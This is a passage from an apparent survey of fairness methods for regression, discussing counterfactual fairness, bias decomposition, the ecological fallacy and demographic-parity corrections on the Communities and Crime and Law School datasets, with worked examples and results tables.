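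*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) uses propensity scores to look for discrimination in past decisions, because simpler comparisons can mistake confounding for discrimination. *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (Ogura and Takeda, 2020) uses them to train fair regression and classification models, and reports that these sometimes outperform an earlier method that allows for explained gaps.

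### Does explaining a gap justify it?

The explanatory variables may themselves result from discrimination. Employers who refused to hire Black workers increased unemployment in Black neighbourhoods, and lenders who refused mortgages there reduced home ownership. A researcher who adjusts for unemployment and home ownership therefore counts part of the effect of discrimination as "explained". The term "explanatory" can also mislead, because *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (2017) defines explanatory attributes as ones that justify a difference in treatment, but a propensity score only measures whether they account for the difference statistically.

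Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that no objective test can settle which variables are legitimate explanations, so they leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. For example, they accept working hours as a reason for a difference in pay between women and men, but they reject being a husband or a wife as a reason because it is too close to gender itself. They also describe a lawsuit against a consultancy firm that rejected job applicants because of their criminal records. Criminal records were correlated with race, and the court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction was not relevant at that stage of hiring.

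This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. Their method also assumes that past decisions discriminated only through the protected attribute itself, not through other variables that stand in for it. This assumption rules out redlining, the practice of treating people differently because of where they live, which is one of the most likely forms of discrimination in data about places.

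The idea also fits university admissions better than crime. An admissions office decides whom to admit, so an unexplained gap could be its fault, but nobody decides how many violent crimes a town will have. An unexplained gap in crime could come from missing variables, policing or the way police record crimes, so calling it "bad discrimination" would assume its cause.

Whether poverty is an acceptable explanation may depend on what the prediction is for. A city that wants to place clinics for victims of violence needs to know where violence is likely, whatever the reason. If the prediction decides which residents the police stop and search, adjusting for poverty could penalize people for the effects of earlier discrimination. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, offers a way to find the parts of a trained model that are closely correlated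 with a protected attribute and also influence its predictions. Someone still has to decide which of those parts are acceptable.

### Direct and indirect bias in linear models

Another approach is to split the gap in a model's predictions instead of the gap in crime itself. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, do this for models of the form

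f(X, S) = β·X + γS + β₀,

where S is the group and X the other columns. They measure unfairness by how far each group's distribution of predictions is from a kind of average of the distributions. If the predictions are normally distributed within each group, this measure is the sum of four parts.

For example, suppose each group contains half of the communities. The model adds 60 crimes per 100,000 for group 1 and 20 for each percentage point of poverty. Poverty averages 8 points higher in group 1. The predictions have a standard deviation of 300 in group 1 and 200 in group 2.

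| Part | Formula | Where it comes from | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | γ² Var(S) | The term for group | 900 |
| Indirect | Var(β·μ_S) | Different average traits | 6,400 |
| Interaction | 2γ Cov(S, β·μ_S) | Direct and indirect effects reinforcing each other | 4,800 |
| Structural | Var(σ_S) | Different spread of predictions | 2,500 |

Here μ_S is the average of the columns in group S, and σ_S is the standard deviation of its predictions. The interaction is a third of the total and cannot be attributed to race or poverty alone. It is negative if the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions.

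To remove all four parts, Tierny and colleagues express each prediction as a number of standard deviations above or below its own group's mean. They then convert it back using the averages of the groups' means and standard deviations. In the example, the average standard deviation is 250, so the coefficient for poverty changes from 20 to 20 × 250/300 = 16.7 in group 1 and to 20 × 250/200 = 25 in group 2.

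They find the same pattern on the Communities and Crime data. The coefficient for race becomes zero, and the coefficients for the other columns change by different amounts in the two groups. The model still uses race, because a community's group determines which coefficients and intercept apply. The formula multiplies every coefficient in a group by the same factor, so the changes don't show which columns cause the indirect bias. Tierny and colleagues offer an approximate split by column, but it leaves out the links between columns, so it would be risky to use on data with four overlapping measures of two-parent families.

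The four parts are calculated only for simulated data. For the real datasets, the best evidence is how the KS distance changes when race is removed from the inputs. The table also includes Chzhen and Schreuder's 2022 method, which corrects only the direct part. Errors are root mean squared errors.

| Linear model | Communities and Crime: KS distance | Error | Law School: KS distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
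| With race | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Without race | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Direct part corrected | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| All four parts corrected | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

On Communities and Crime, removing race reduces the KS distance by only a tenth, so most of the gap in predictions comes from other columns. Some of those columns may also contain racial information. For example, if the inputs still include the share of white residents, they identify the group almost perfectly. Correcting all four parts nearly closes the gap but raises the error from roughly 365 to 460 crimes per 100,000 residents.

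Removing race from the Law School data reduces the KS distance by 70%, and Tierny and colleagues conclude that direct bias dominates. "Direct" only means that the model uses race to predict different grades for students whose other recorded data are the same. Low expectations, differences in preparation or differences between schools could all lead the model to do this.

The result may also not apply to first-year law school grades. Tierny and colleagues describe the target as a grade average scaled from 0 to 1, but their error and goodness of fit imply a standard deviation of about 0.40, which is implausibly large on that scale but about right for undergraduate averages in grade points. The KS distance of 0.13 is also surprisingly small, because LSAT scores alone have a KS distance of about 0.35 between white and non-white students. A model that relied mainly on LSAT scores would have a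 much wider gap, so this one probably had an unusual target or set of inputs.

### Communities are not people

A correlation across communities need not hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is called the *ecological fallacy*. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration. In the 1930 US census, immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, because immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born residents were unusually literate.

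The same thing could happen with crime. Suppose there are two towns with 100,000 residents each, and that residents commit all the crimes.

| | Black share | Crimes by Black residents, per 100,000 of them | Crimes by other residents, per 100,000 of them | Town's crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 110 | 210 | 200 |
| Town B | 50% | 900 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

In each town, Black residents commit fewer crimes per head than other residents. But the town with the larger Black share has five times as much crime, perhaps because its factory closed. A straight line through the two towns rises by 20 crimes per 100,000 residents for each percentage point of Black residents. Someone who took that line to describe individuals would conclude that Black residents commit 2,000 crimes per 100,000 people and other residents commit none.

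We can't tell from the Communities and Crime table whether anything like this happened, because it has no column for the race of offenders or victims. Correlations are also usually stronger across communities than across individuals, since averaging removes most of the variation among people in the same place. The correlation of 0.74 between never-married births and crime is therefore weak evidence of how likely any particular child is to commit a crime or become a victim.

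### Recorded crime is not all crime

The target counts only crimes that the police learned of and recorded. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 violent crimes per 100,000 residents. In the first, victims report half of the crimes and the police record 90% of the reports, so the recorded rate is 450. In the second, victims report 60% and the police record every report, so the recorded rate is 600. The second town appears to have a third more violent crime than the first, although their true rates are equal.

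If the reporting or recording of crime varies with a town's racial make-up, it will distort the racial gap in crime, in a direction that is hard to predict. People who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, which would make the gap look too small in towns where many Black residents distrust them. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could have the opposite effect, because officers would see more of the crimes there. These effects are hard to separate using the table, since most communities have no police figures. Among those that do, the correlation between officers per head and violent crime is only 0.15, and it could be positive because more police record more crime or because places with more crime hire more police.

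Police learn of most murders, so murder rates would offer a partial check on whether differences in reporting explain the gaps. If the gap in murders were about as large in relative terms as the gap in assaults, this explanation would be less likely. At the average rate, a town of median size would have only one or two murders a year, so the comparison would need averages over hundreds of towns.

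Most fairness measures can't detect errors in how crime was recorded. A model that reproduced every error exactly would satisfy both separation and bounded group loss. Enforcing demographic parity would remove real differences in crime from the predictions along with the false ones.

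## Can causal models separate unfair influence from the rest in the Law School data?

A causal model can separate the influence of race on grades and test scores from everything else, but only after a researcher has made assumptions about what race influences and how. Researchers can test few of those assumptions with the Law School data. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), the best-known attempt at this separation, uses these data as its main example.

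### What counterfactual fairness requires

A prediction is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Kusner and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a), for every y and every other group a′.

Here Ŷ is the prediction and U stands for unrecorded background factors. A←a′ means that we set the protected attribute to a′ and let everything it influences change with it. Both sides of the equation start from the person's actual record, x and a. The definition therefore compares a Black student with the same student imagined as another race, possibly with different scores, rather than with a white student who has the same scores.

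Finding out what would have happened takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from the person's actual record.
2. Change the protected attribute.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute, keeping the background factors fixed.

Deleting race from the inputs does not separate unfair influence from the rest, and can make predictions less fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars will overcharge members of this group. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can work out how strongly a red car indicates that driver's aggression, and charge only for the aggression.

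A prediction is counterfactually fair if it is based only on things that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex influence UGPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades in the Law School data, so no academic column qualifies. They therefore had to estimate something that race and sex do not influence and that the data do not record.

### The knowledge model and the residual model

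In one of their models, an unrecorded quantity called *knowledge* (K) affects both scores and the first-year average. Race (R) and sex (S) affect them too, but not knowledge itself:

- UGPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))
- First-year average ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)
- K ~ Normal(0, 1)

Kusner and colleagues estimated each student's knowledge from scores, race and sex, and predicted first-year grades from that estimate alone. If two students have the same scores, the estimate is usually higher for the one from the lower-scoring group.

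The alternative has no knowledge variable. It treats each score as a part that race and sex determine plus a remainder:

- UGPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁
- LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂

A regression predicts a student's score from race and sex, and subtracting that prediction from the actual score gives the *residual*. A second regression predicts first-year grades from the residuals e₁ and e₂. This model makes the stronger assumption that a student's residuals would have been exactly the same had the student been of another race.

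Consider a Black student with an LSAT score of 35 and a UGPA of 3.10. If we ignore sex and compare only Black and white students, the regression on race simply returns each group's average. Wightman's averages are 29.4 and 2.90 for Black students and 37.5 and 3.26 for white students. The student's residuals are therefore

35 − 29.4 = 5.6 LSAT points and 3.10 − 2.90 = 0.20 grade points.

If the same person had been white, they would have had an LSAT score of 37.5 + 5.6 = 43.1 and a UGPA of 3.46. The residuals would not have changed, so the prediction would have stayed the same.

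Kusner and colleagues do not publish the coefficients of the second regression, so the next table uses invented values of 0.05 standard deviations of first-year grades per LSAT point and 0.2 per grade point. The assumed averages for first-year grades are −0.98 for Black students, 0.15 for white students and 0.08 overall. These numbers roughly reproduce the gaps that Clydesdale found before and after adjusting for scores.

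| | Black student | White student with the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT residual | 5.6 | −2.5 |
| UGPA residual | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Prediction from residuals | 0.08 + 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.08 − 0.125 − 0.032 = −0.08 |
| Prediction from scores and race | −0.98 + 0.28 + 0.04 = −0.66 | 0.15 − 0.125 − 0.032 = −0.01 |

The ordinary model predicts lower grades for the Black student than for the white student, and the residual model predicts higher ones. But with least squares, a regression on the residuals gives LSAT and UGPA exactly the same coefficients as a regression on scores, race and sex. The residual model is the ordinary model with the group average replaced by the overall average, so both models rank students of the same race and sex in the same order.

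### What the fair models cost in accuracy

Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 students, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The errors below are root mean squared errors in predicting the first-year average.

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, UGPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, UGPA | 0.894 |
| Fair, from residuals | e₁, e₂ | 0.918 |
| Fair, from knowledge | K | 0.929 |

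The residual model's error is only 5% higher than the full model's, but none of the models predicts grades well. Standardized first-year grades have a standard deviation of about 1, so predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. Compared with that baseline, the full model reduces the squared error by about 24%, the residual model by 16% and the knowledge model by 14%. The fair models thus lose a third or more of the full model's improvement over the baseline.

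Part of this loss is intended. If unfair treatment lowers Black students' first-year grades, a fair model shouldn't reproduce the effect, so it will look inaccurate when judged against those grades. In the example above, the residual model's predictions for Black students average 1.06 standard deviations above their actual grades.

A school that used such predictions to admit students would still expose them to whatever lowered the grades. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) considers this a more fundamental criticism than any technical one. Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, concedes that some candidates may be better served by a less demanding programme, which is close to Sander's argument about affirmative action. In response, Silva proposes that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by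 making it easy for struggling students to transfer.

Kusner and colleagues also checked how unfair the full and unaware models were. They simulated students from the knowledge model, changed their race or sex, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on either score. The unaware model's predictions shifted similarly, but less. The test is only valid if the knowledge model is true, so it doesn't show whether the fair models are fair to real students.

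### Assumptions that the data contradict or cannot test

At least one part of the knowledge model doesn't fit the data. The model gives LSAT scores a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The scores average about 37, so the model implies a standard deviation of at least √37, or 6.1, even among students with the same knowledge, race and sex. The actual standard deviation across all students is only 5.5. The model therefore treats the LSAT as noisier than it is and probably relies on it too little when estimating knowledge. This may be one reason its error is higher than the residual model's.

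Both models also assume that the background factors have the same distribution in every racial group. Even if this is true of young people as a whole, it may not be true of the people law schools admit. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) emphasize this kind of selection effect in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*.

Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, and worse schooling lowers every test score in group 2 by 1. A law school admits everyone with a score of at least 0. Members of group 1 need an ability of at least 0 to get in, while members of group 2 need at least 1. Among those admitted, ability averages 0.80 in group 1 and 1.53 in group 2.

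The residual method compares each student with the admitted students of the same group. A student with an ability of 1.5 gets a residual of 0.70 in group 1 but −0.03 in group 2. The method was supposed to treat these two students alike, but it penalizes the one who had to overcome more. If the school lowered its cut-off for group 2 by exactly 1, the error would disappear, and if it lowered the cut-off further, the error would reverse. The Law School data contain no rejected applicants, so we can't tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

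An example from Fawkes and colleagues, which Silva quotes, raises the same problem. In it, some law school applicants have a disability that halves the hours they can study. Anyone who still scores well enough to apply is exceptional, but the model, in removing the disability, would turn such a person into an average applicant. Silva disagrees, and compares two applicants with an LSAT score of 35, one of them disabled. The disabled applicant would have scored at least 35 without the disability, and the other at most 35 with it. Any prediction that increases with both the actual and the imagined score will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

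Silva's argument establishes which of the two applicants ranks higher, but not by how much. If only exceptional disabled people apply, their average score is already high, so a model that estimates the effect of the disability from group averages will underestimate it.

Some philosophers also question whether it makes sense to imagine a person with a different race and nearly everything else unchanged. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) asks researchers to state what they take race to be and what justifies keeping the rest of the person fixed. Kusner and colleagues reply that race is shorthand for many specific things that we could change one at a time, such as the name on a job application. That is a fair answer for hiring experiments, but in the Law School data, a new name on the application would not change the LSAT score a student already has. The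 models require a far larger change, including to the family's wealth and the schools the student went to, and they treat all of it as the effect of race.

### Fairness under several causal models at once

Researchers who disagree about the causal model could ask for predictions that are fair under each candidate. Russell, Kusner and colleagues explain in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) why exact fairness under every model is too strict a requirement. Each model implies different imagined scores for the same student, and the prediction must be the same for all of them. As the number of models grows, only a constant prediction satisfies every requirement. If the models include random noise, two may be enough to rule out any other prediction.

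They therefore allow small differences. A prediction f is approximately fair if

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε,

where x_{A←a′} is the student's record as it would have been in group a′. In the knowledge model, the imagined record is uncertain, so the condition has to hold only with probability 1 − δ. During training, any excess over ε adds a penalty. If ε is 0.1 and changing a student's race changes the prediction from 0.30 to 0.52, the penalty is 0.12 under that model. The method adds up the penalties for all students and models, multiplies the sum by a weight λ, and adds it to the prediction error.

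On the Law School data, Russell and colleagues compared only Black and white students and used the residual model and the knowledge model as the two candidates. For each ε and δ, they chose the smallest λ at which the condition held for 95% of students under both models. In the published curves, the error rises from the level of an unconstrained model towards that of a constant prediction as ε shrinks.

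The method has the practical advantage of needing the causal models only for training. Averaging the fair predictors from several models can give a predictor that is unfair under every one of them, and the method avoids this problem too. But it protects only against disagreements among the models that someone has listed. Both models here assume that race and the background factors are unrelated among admitted students, so requiring fairness under both does not address the effects of selection through admissions.

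### Hidden confounding between grades and test scores

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure what happens when the causal model leaves out a common cause. In their model of the Law School data, race influences UGPA and LSAT scores, and UGPA also influences LSAT scores. Something unrecorded, such as help from parents, might raise both scores, which would make their residuals correlated. Their test has five steps:

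1. Fit the model without any such correlation, and train a fair predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit a second model in which the residuals have a chosen correlation p.
3. Use the second model to work out each student's scores had the student's race been different.
4. Turn these scores into residuals with the original model, and predict again.
5. Average the squared difference between the old and new predictions.

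The result is zero if the original predictor is still fair. On the Law School data, it jumps as soon as p moves away from 0, rises gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then increases sharply. Negative correlations raise it less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a small error in the form of the model and the final one from numerical instability. The nearly flat middle of the curve is therefore the part that reflects confounding.

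A simple calculation suggests why that stretch is so flat. If every relationship were linear, with the same slope in each group, this kind of confounding would do no harm. White students score 8.1 LSAT points higher than Black students on average. One model might attribute 7 of these points to race directly and 1.1 to higher undergraduate grades, while another attributes 5 and 3.1. Both add 8.1 points when estimating what a Black student would have scored if white, so an error in dividing the gap doesn't change the total. The error matters only if the relationships are curved or differ between groups, which the polynomial models of Kilbertus and colleagues allow.

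They also report that a full model and an unaware model are less fair than their predictor at every level of confounding, but this comparison uses two different measures. For their own predictor, they measure how much predictions change with race. For the other two, they measure how far predictions are from the fair predictor's on the real data. A model could be far from the fair predictor because it is unfair, or just because it gives more weight to the LSAT.

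### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so it needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it amounts to the same thing as counterfactual fairness.

One half of the argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor. This predictor depends only on background factors, which have the same distribution in every group, so its predictions must too. Silva accepts this reasoning for the basic definition and the simplest causal graph. The reasoning can fail if the predictor also uses traits that are related to race but not influenced by it, or if only some of the paths from race to the outcome count as unfair.

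The other half starts from a predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define the background factor as this predictor's output, then define a new predictor that returns that factor. The factor has the same distribution in every group, and changing race while holding the factor fixed doesn't change the new predictor's output, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

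Silva contests this step, arguing that it confuses a number calculated from the data with a cause of the data. The number might not have stayed the same if a given student had been of a different race.

Silva gives an example of a prediction that satisfies demographic parity but isn't counterfactually fair. The prediction is the student's score in standard deviations above or below the group average. If scores are normally distributed, the prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores that the same student would get as a member of group 0 and as a member of group 1. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and take a student who is 1 standard deviation above the average of group 0. As a member of group 1, the student's expected score would be 0.5 standard deviations above that group's average, give or take 0.87. The prediction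 would probably change, so it isn't counterfactually fair. It would be certain to stay the same only if ρ were 1.

Nobody can estimate ρ, because no student sits the test as a member of both groups. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would show only one score per person. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that different equations can predict the same result for every experiment but different results for what would have happened to an individual. The residual model assumes that ρ is 1.

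Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate part of this objection. They cite earlier work showing that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a fixed causal model, and say they consider a different case, in which the researcher may choose the model. On that reading, their theorem is correct but we can learn little about fairness from it, because the researcher can pick a causal model to suit the predictor. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* proves a similar result for classifiers and presents it as an ethical risk, since a company could use it to make a discriminatory classifier look fair.

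### The Law School experiment behind the dispute

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six methods on the Law School data. Two of them are simple corrections to the full model's predictions. If ȳ is a prediction, μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions in the student's group, and μ and σ are those for all students, the normal correction is

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μ_a) / σ_a.

The rank correction instead replaces the value of a student at the 80th percentile of their group with the value at the 80th percentile of all students. The H statistic in the table, from the Kruskal-Wallis test, measures how much the average rank of the predictions differs between four groups defined by race and sex. With four groups, an H above 7.8 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

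| Method | Error | H statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | 829 |
| Unaware | 0.933 | 221 |
| Knowledge | 0.936 | 0.35 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | 69.3 |
| Normal correction | 0.919 | 0.17 |
| Rank correction | 0.921 | 0.04 |

The residual model has a lower error than either simple correction, although the abstract states that the corrections beat all three earlier methods in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The corrections do beat the knowledge model, which has a higher error and needs far more computation.

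The residual model's predictions fail the test for demographic parity because its residuals differ between groups (p is 0.013 for UGPA and far smaller for the LSAT). This is evidence against the assumption that the residuals are unrelated to race and sex. The regression makes the average residual about equal across groups, so the remaining difference is probably in the shape of the distributions. No LSAT score is above 48, and high scorers bunching up beneath that ceiling could produce such a difference. The failure is also smaller than it looks from the p-values, because with thousands of students even small differences become significant. The residual model's H statistic is only 8% of the full model's.

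Rosenblatt and Witter then ranked 40 Black men by their predicted grades under each method. The two corrections necessarily kept the full model's order, while the other three methods changed it drastically. Rosenblatt and Witter consider this reordering a defect, since a student who does better than another of the same race and sex under unfair conditions should also do better under fair ones.

Silva replies that we should expect the order to change when the methods use different information and none predicts grades well. To illustrate, Silva applied the rank correction to the full model's predictions and to students' actual grades. The two rankings of 40 Black students agreed only weakly, so keeping the full model's order has little value in itself.

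That reply is persuasive for the knowledge model but not for the residual model. If the residual and full models are both least-squares regressions on the same data, they should rank students of the same race and sex identically. The unaware model's error is also suspicious. It should be lower than the residual model's, as it was for Kusner and colleagues, because raw scores, unlike residuals, can predict part of the racial gap in grades. Rosenblatt and Witter fitted their regressions with a step-by-step optimizer, and some of the fits may have stopped before reaching the best solution.

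On this dataset, the simplest causal method and the simplest parity correction are nearly the same. Both subtract the group average from the full model's prediction, and the normal correction also equalizes the spread. As Silva argues, they are so similar because the residual model makes such strong assumptions. The two approaches could differ under another model of the same students, and we could not determine from the data which was right.

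### Counterfactuals without a causal graph

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* replaces the structural equations with *optimal transport*, which matches two distributions by minimizing a total distance, here the squared distance between paired records. For a single score, this means pairing people by rank. Suppose three Black students have LSAT scores of 24, 29 and 35, and three white students have 33, 38 and 41. The table shows what each Black student would have scored as a white student under the two methods.

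| Actual score | Residual model | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 32 | 33 |
| 29 | 37 | 38 |
| 35 | 43 | 41 |

The residual model adds the 8-point difference in averages to every score. Optimal transport uses only values found among white students, so it can't produce an impossible record. On the Law School data, the residual model gave some students a UGPA above 4.0, the top of the scale. Optimal transport, estimated from 800 students in each group, avoided this but matched a few students with unusual records poorly. Otherwise, the two methods produced fairly similar results.

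The similarity has a mathematical explanation. If the causal model is linear with additive residuals, and nothing influences both race and the scores, optimal transport produces the same imagined records as the causal model. If race changes the relationship between the scores, optimal transport can produce the wrong records.

The method replaces a causal graph with the assumptions that race is unrelated to the background factors and that changing students' race would change their records as little as possible overall. Selective admission threatens the first assumption. The second is again a choice about ρ, because pairing students by rank assumes that their order would stay the same.

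Another approach adjusts the whole dataset before training. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) proposes to train, evaluate and predict in a "warped" world, where the protected attribute has no unfair effects. First-year grades would change along with the scores, so the model would no longer learn from grades that may be unfair. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that predictions in such a world are fair to both groups and individuals, which counterfactual fairness alone does not ensure.

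Privilege scores, a method from 2025, compare the prediction for a person in the real world with the prediction for the same person in a fair one. A positive score means the person benefits from the protected attribute. In the worked example, if we took the residual model's world as the fair one, the Black student would have a score of −0.66 − 0.40 = −1.06. The white student with the same LSAT and UGPA would have a score of 0.07. Such scores could help a school decide whom to support, but they depend on every assumption behind the fair world. The method still needs a causal graph to determine which columns to adjust.

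FairPFN (2025) is a neural network for tabular data that its developers pretrained on many synthetic datasets. They generated each dataset from a causal model, so they knew what the outcomes would have been without the effect of the protected attribute, and they trained the network to predict those outcomes. A user can then apply it to a real table without supplying a causal graph, but this relies on the assumption that the real table arose in much the same way as the synthetic ones. If two causal models would produce the same table of law students but imply different scores for those students had they been of another race, the network's output depends on which kind of model was more common in its training.

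## How well do fair regression methods work on the two datasets?

Fair regression methods can bring predictions close to demographic parity on both datasets. One method cut the KS distance of a crime model from 0.45 to 0.08, close to what chance alone would produce, but raised its mean squared error by 65%. Parity often seems to increase error less on the Law School data, partly because the minority group is smaller and grades are hard to predict, and partly because papers use different targets.

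### Early methods

In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk and colleagues train a linear or logistic model to minimize its prediction error plus λ times a penalty for unfairness. The penalty compares pairs of cases, one from each group, and has two main versions:

- individual penalty = average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²
- group penalty = square of the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))

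For numerical targets, the weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) is exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). It equals 1 when the two outcomes are the same and about 0.02 when they are two standard deviations apart. The penalty therefore applies mostly to pairs with similar outcomes, which makes it closer to separation than to demographic parity.

Suppose each of two group 1 towns is paired with a town from the other group that has the same crime rate. The model predicts a rate 0.3 higher for the group 1 town in one pair and 0.3 lower in the other. The individual penalty is 0.09, but the group penalty is 0 because the differences cancel.

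Berk and colleagues summarize the cost with the *price of fairness*. If α is the share of the original penalty that may remain, then

price(α) = (lowest error with at most α of the original penalty) / (lowest error without a limit).

A price of fairness of 1.2 at α = 0.1 means that removing 90% of the fairness penalty raises the error by 20%. As α fell, the price rose steadily on the Communities and Crime and Law School datasets, but only mildly on COMPAS. Training a separate model for each group barely improved the results on most datasets, but for the group penalty on the Law School data, the price was considerably higher with a single model.

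These results are of little use for judging fairness by race. In the Law School experiment, Berk and colleagues predict bar passage with sex as the protected attribute, and women and men passed at almost the same rate. In the crime experiment, they describe the minority group as 227 communities where the share of Black residents is higher than that of any other group. They name "blackPerCap" as the column for this share, but it holds the per capita income of Black residents. If they used the columns they name, they grouped communities by relative incomes instead of racial makeup. They also estimated the fairness penalty from only 454 random pairs of communities, out of about 400,000 possible pairs.

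Komiyama and colleagues (2018) instead put a cap on how much of the variance in predictions the protected attributes explain. With two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the data, the condition is

p(1 − p) × (gap between the groups' average predictions)² / (variance of all predictions) ≤ ε.

If two groups are equal in size, their average predictions differ by 0.2, and the standard deviation of all predictions is 0.2, then group membership explains 25% of the variance in the predictions. Setting ε to 0 makes the average predictions equal, but does not ensure that the same share of each group is above a cut-off.

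Agarwal and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 by requiring parity at every cut-off. Their method turns regression into weighted classification:

1. Round the predictions to a grid, which had 40 values in their experiments.
2. Replace each prediction with a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each grid value z: is the prediction at least z?
3. Give every "yes" a cost. If the loss is half the squared error, the cost is z − y, where y is the true outcome. For a student with a grade of 0.5, a "yes" at 0.3 costs −0.2, which is a gain, and a "yes" at 0.8 costs 0.3.
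4. Train a model to minimize the total cost, and compare each group's share of "yes" answers with the whole population's at every grid value.
5. Raise the cost of a "yes" for a group whose share is too high, lower it for a group whose share is too low, and train again.

The final predictor picks one of the models from these rounds at random, so the same student could get two different predictions. Averaging the models would avoid this, but the averaged predictions might not satisfy parity. A faster version, which trains ordinary least-squares models on adjusted targets, performed about as well.

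Agarwal and colleagues found that their method greatly reduced disparity on both datasets. Accuracy fell slightly on the Law School data and more on Communities and Crime. They suggest treating such a loss as a reason to check the quality of each group's data. Their method also did better than a linear model that only removes the correlation between predictions and race. They tested only linear models on the crime data because tree ensembles overfitted the smaller datasets. Their experiments did not cover bounded group loss.

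### Averaging predictions by rank

Chzhen and colleagues proved in 2020 which predictor has the lowest squared error among all those that satisfy demographic parity, if the method may use race when predicting. It converts each prediction to a rank within its group, then replaces it with the weighted average of all groups' predictions at that rank:

g(x, s) = Σ p_{s′} × Q_{s′}(F_s(f(x, s))), summed over all groups s′.

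Here f(x, s) is the original prediction for a case in group s. F_s gives the share of group s with predictions at or below that value, Q_{s′} gives the prediction at the same rank in group s′, and p_{s′} is the share of all cases in group s′.

For example, suppose a model predicts violent crimes per 100,000 residents for three towns in each of two groups.

| Rank within group | Group 1 | Group 2 | New prediction for both |
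|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 400 | 250 |
| Middle | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| Highest | 800 | 1,500 | 1,150 |

The KS distance falls from 0.67 to 0, and the average over all six towns stays at 667. The order within each group stays the same, but the order across groups can change. The prediction for one group 1 town rises from 800 to 1,150, while the prediction for one group 2 town falls from 900 to 600. A state that used these predictions to fund clinics for victims of violence would favour the town with the lower original prediction.

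The smaller group's predictions change more. If group 1 made up 80% of all towns, the new predictions would be 160, 420 and 940. Group 1's predictions would rise by 60, 120 and 140, and group 2's would fall by 240, 480 and 560. Non-white students are the smaller group in the Law School data, so their predictions change more than white students' do.

Researchers can apply the formula to any trained model. They need extra rows that include the inputs and the group, but not necessarily the outcome. They split each group's rows in half, using one half to estimate the ranks and the other to estimate the predicted value at each rank. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to each prediction to break ties.

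The theory guarantees that the method's expected KS distance is at most 6 / √(N + 1), where N is the number of extra rows in the smaller group. Guaranteeing an expected distance of at most 0.1 would take 3,599 extra rows in each group, more than the whole Communities and Crime dataset contains. In practice, the method does much better than this bound.

### Results before and after

Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on 30 random splits, using 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing. The table gives average mean squared errors and KS distances. "Kernel" refers to a regression method that can fit curved relationships.

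| Model | Communities and Crime: error | KS distance | Law School: error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.033 | 0.55 | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| Linear, Berk and colleagues | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.121 | 0.10 |
| Linear, rank averaging | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.141 | 0.02 |
| Kernel | 0.024 | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
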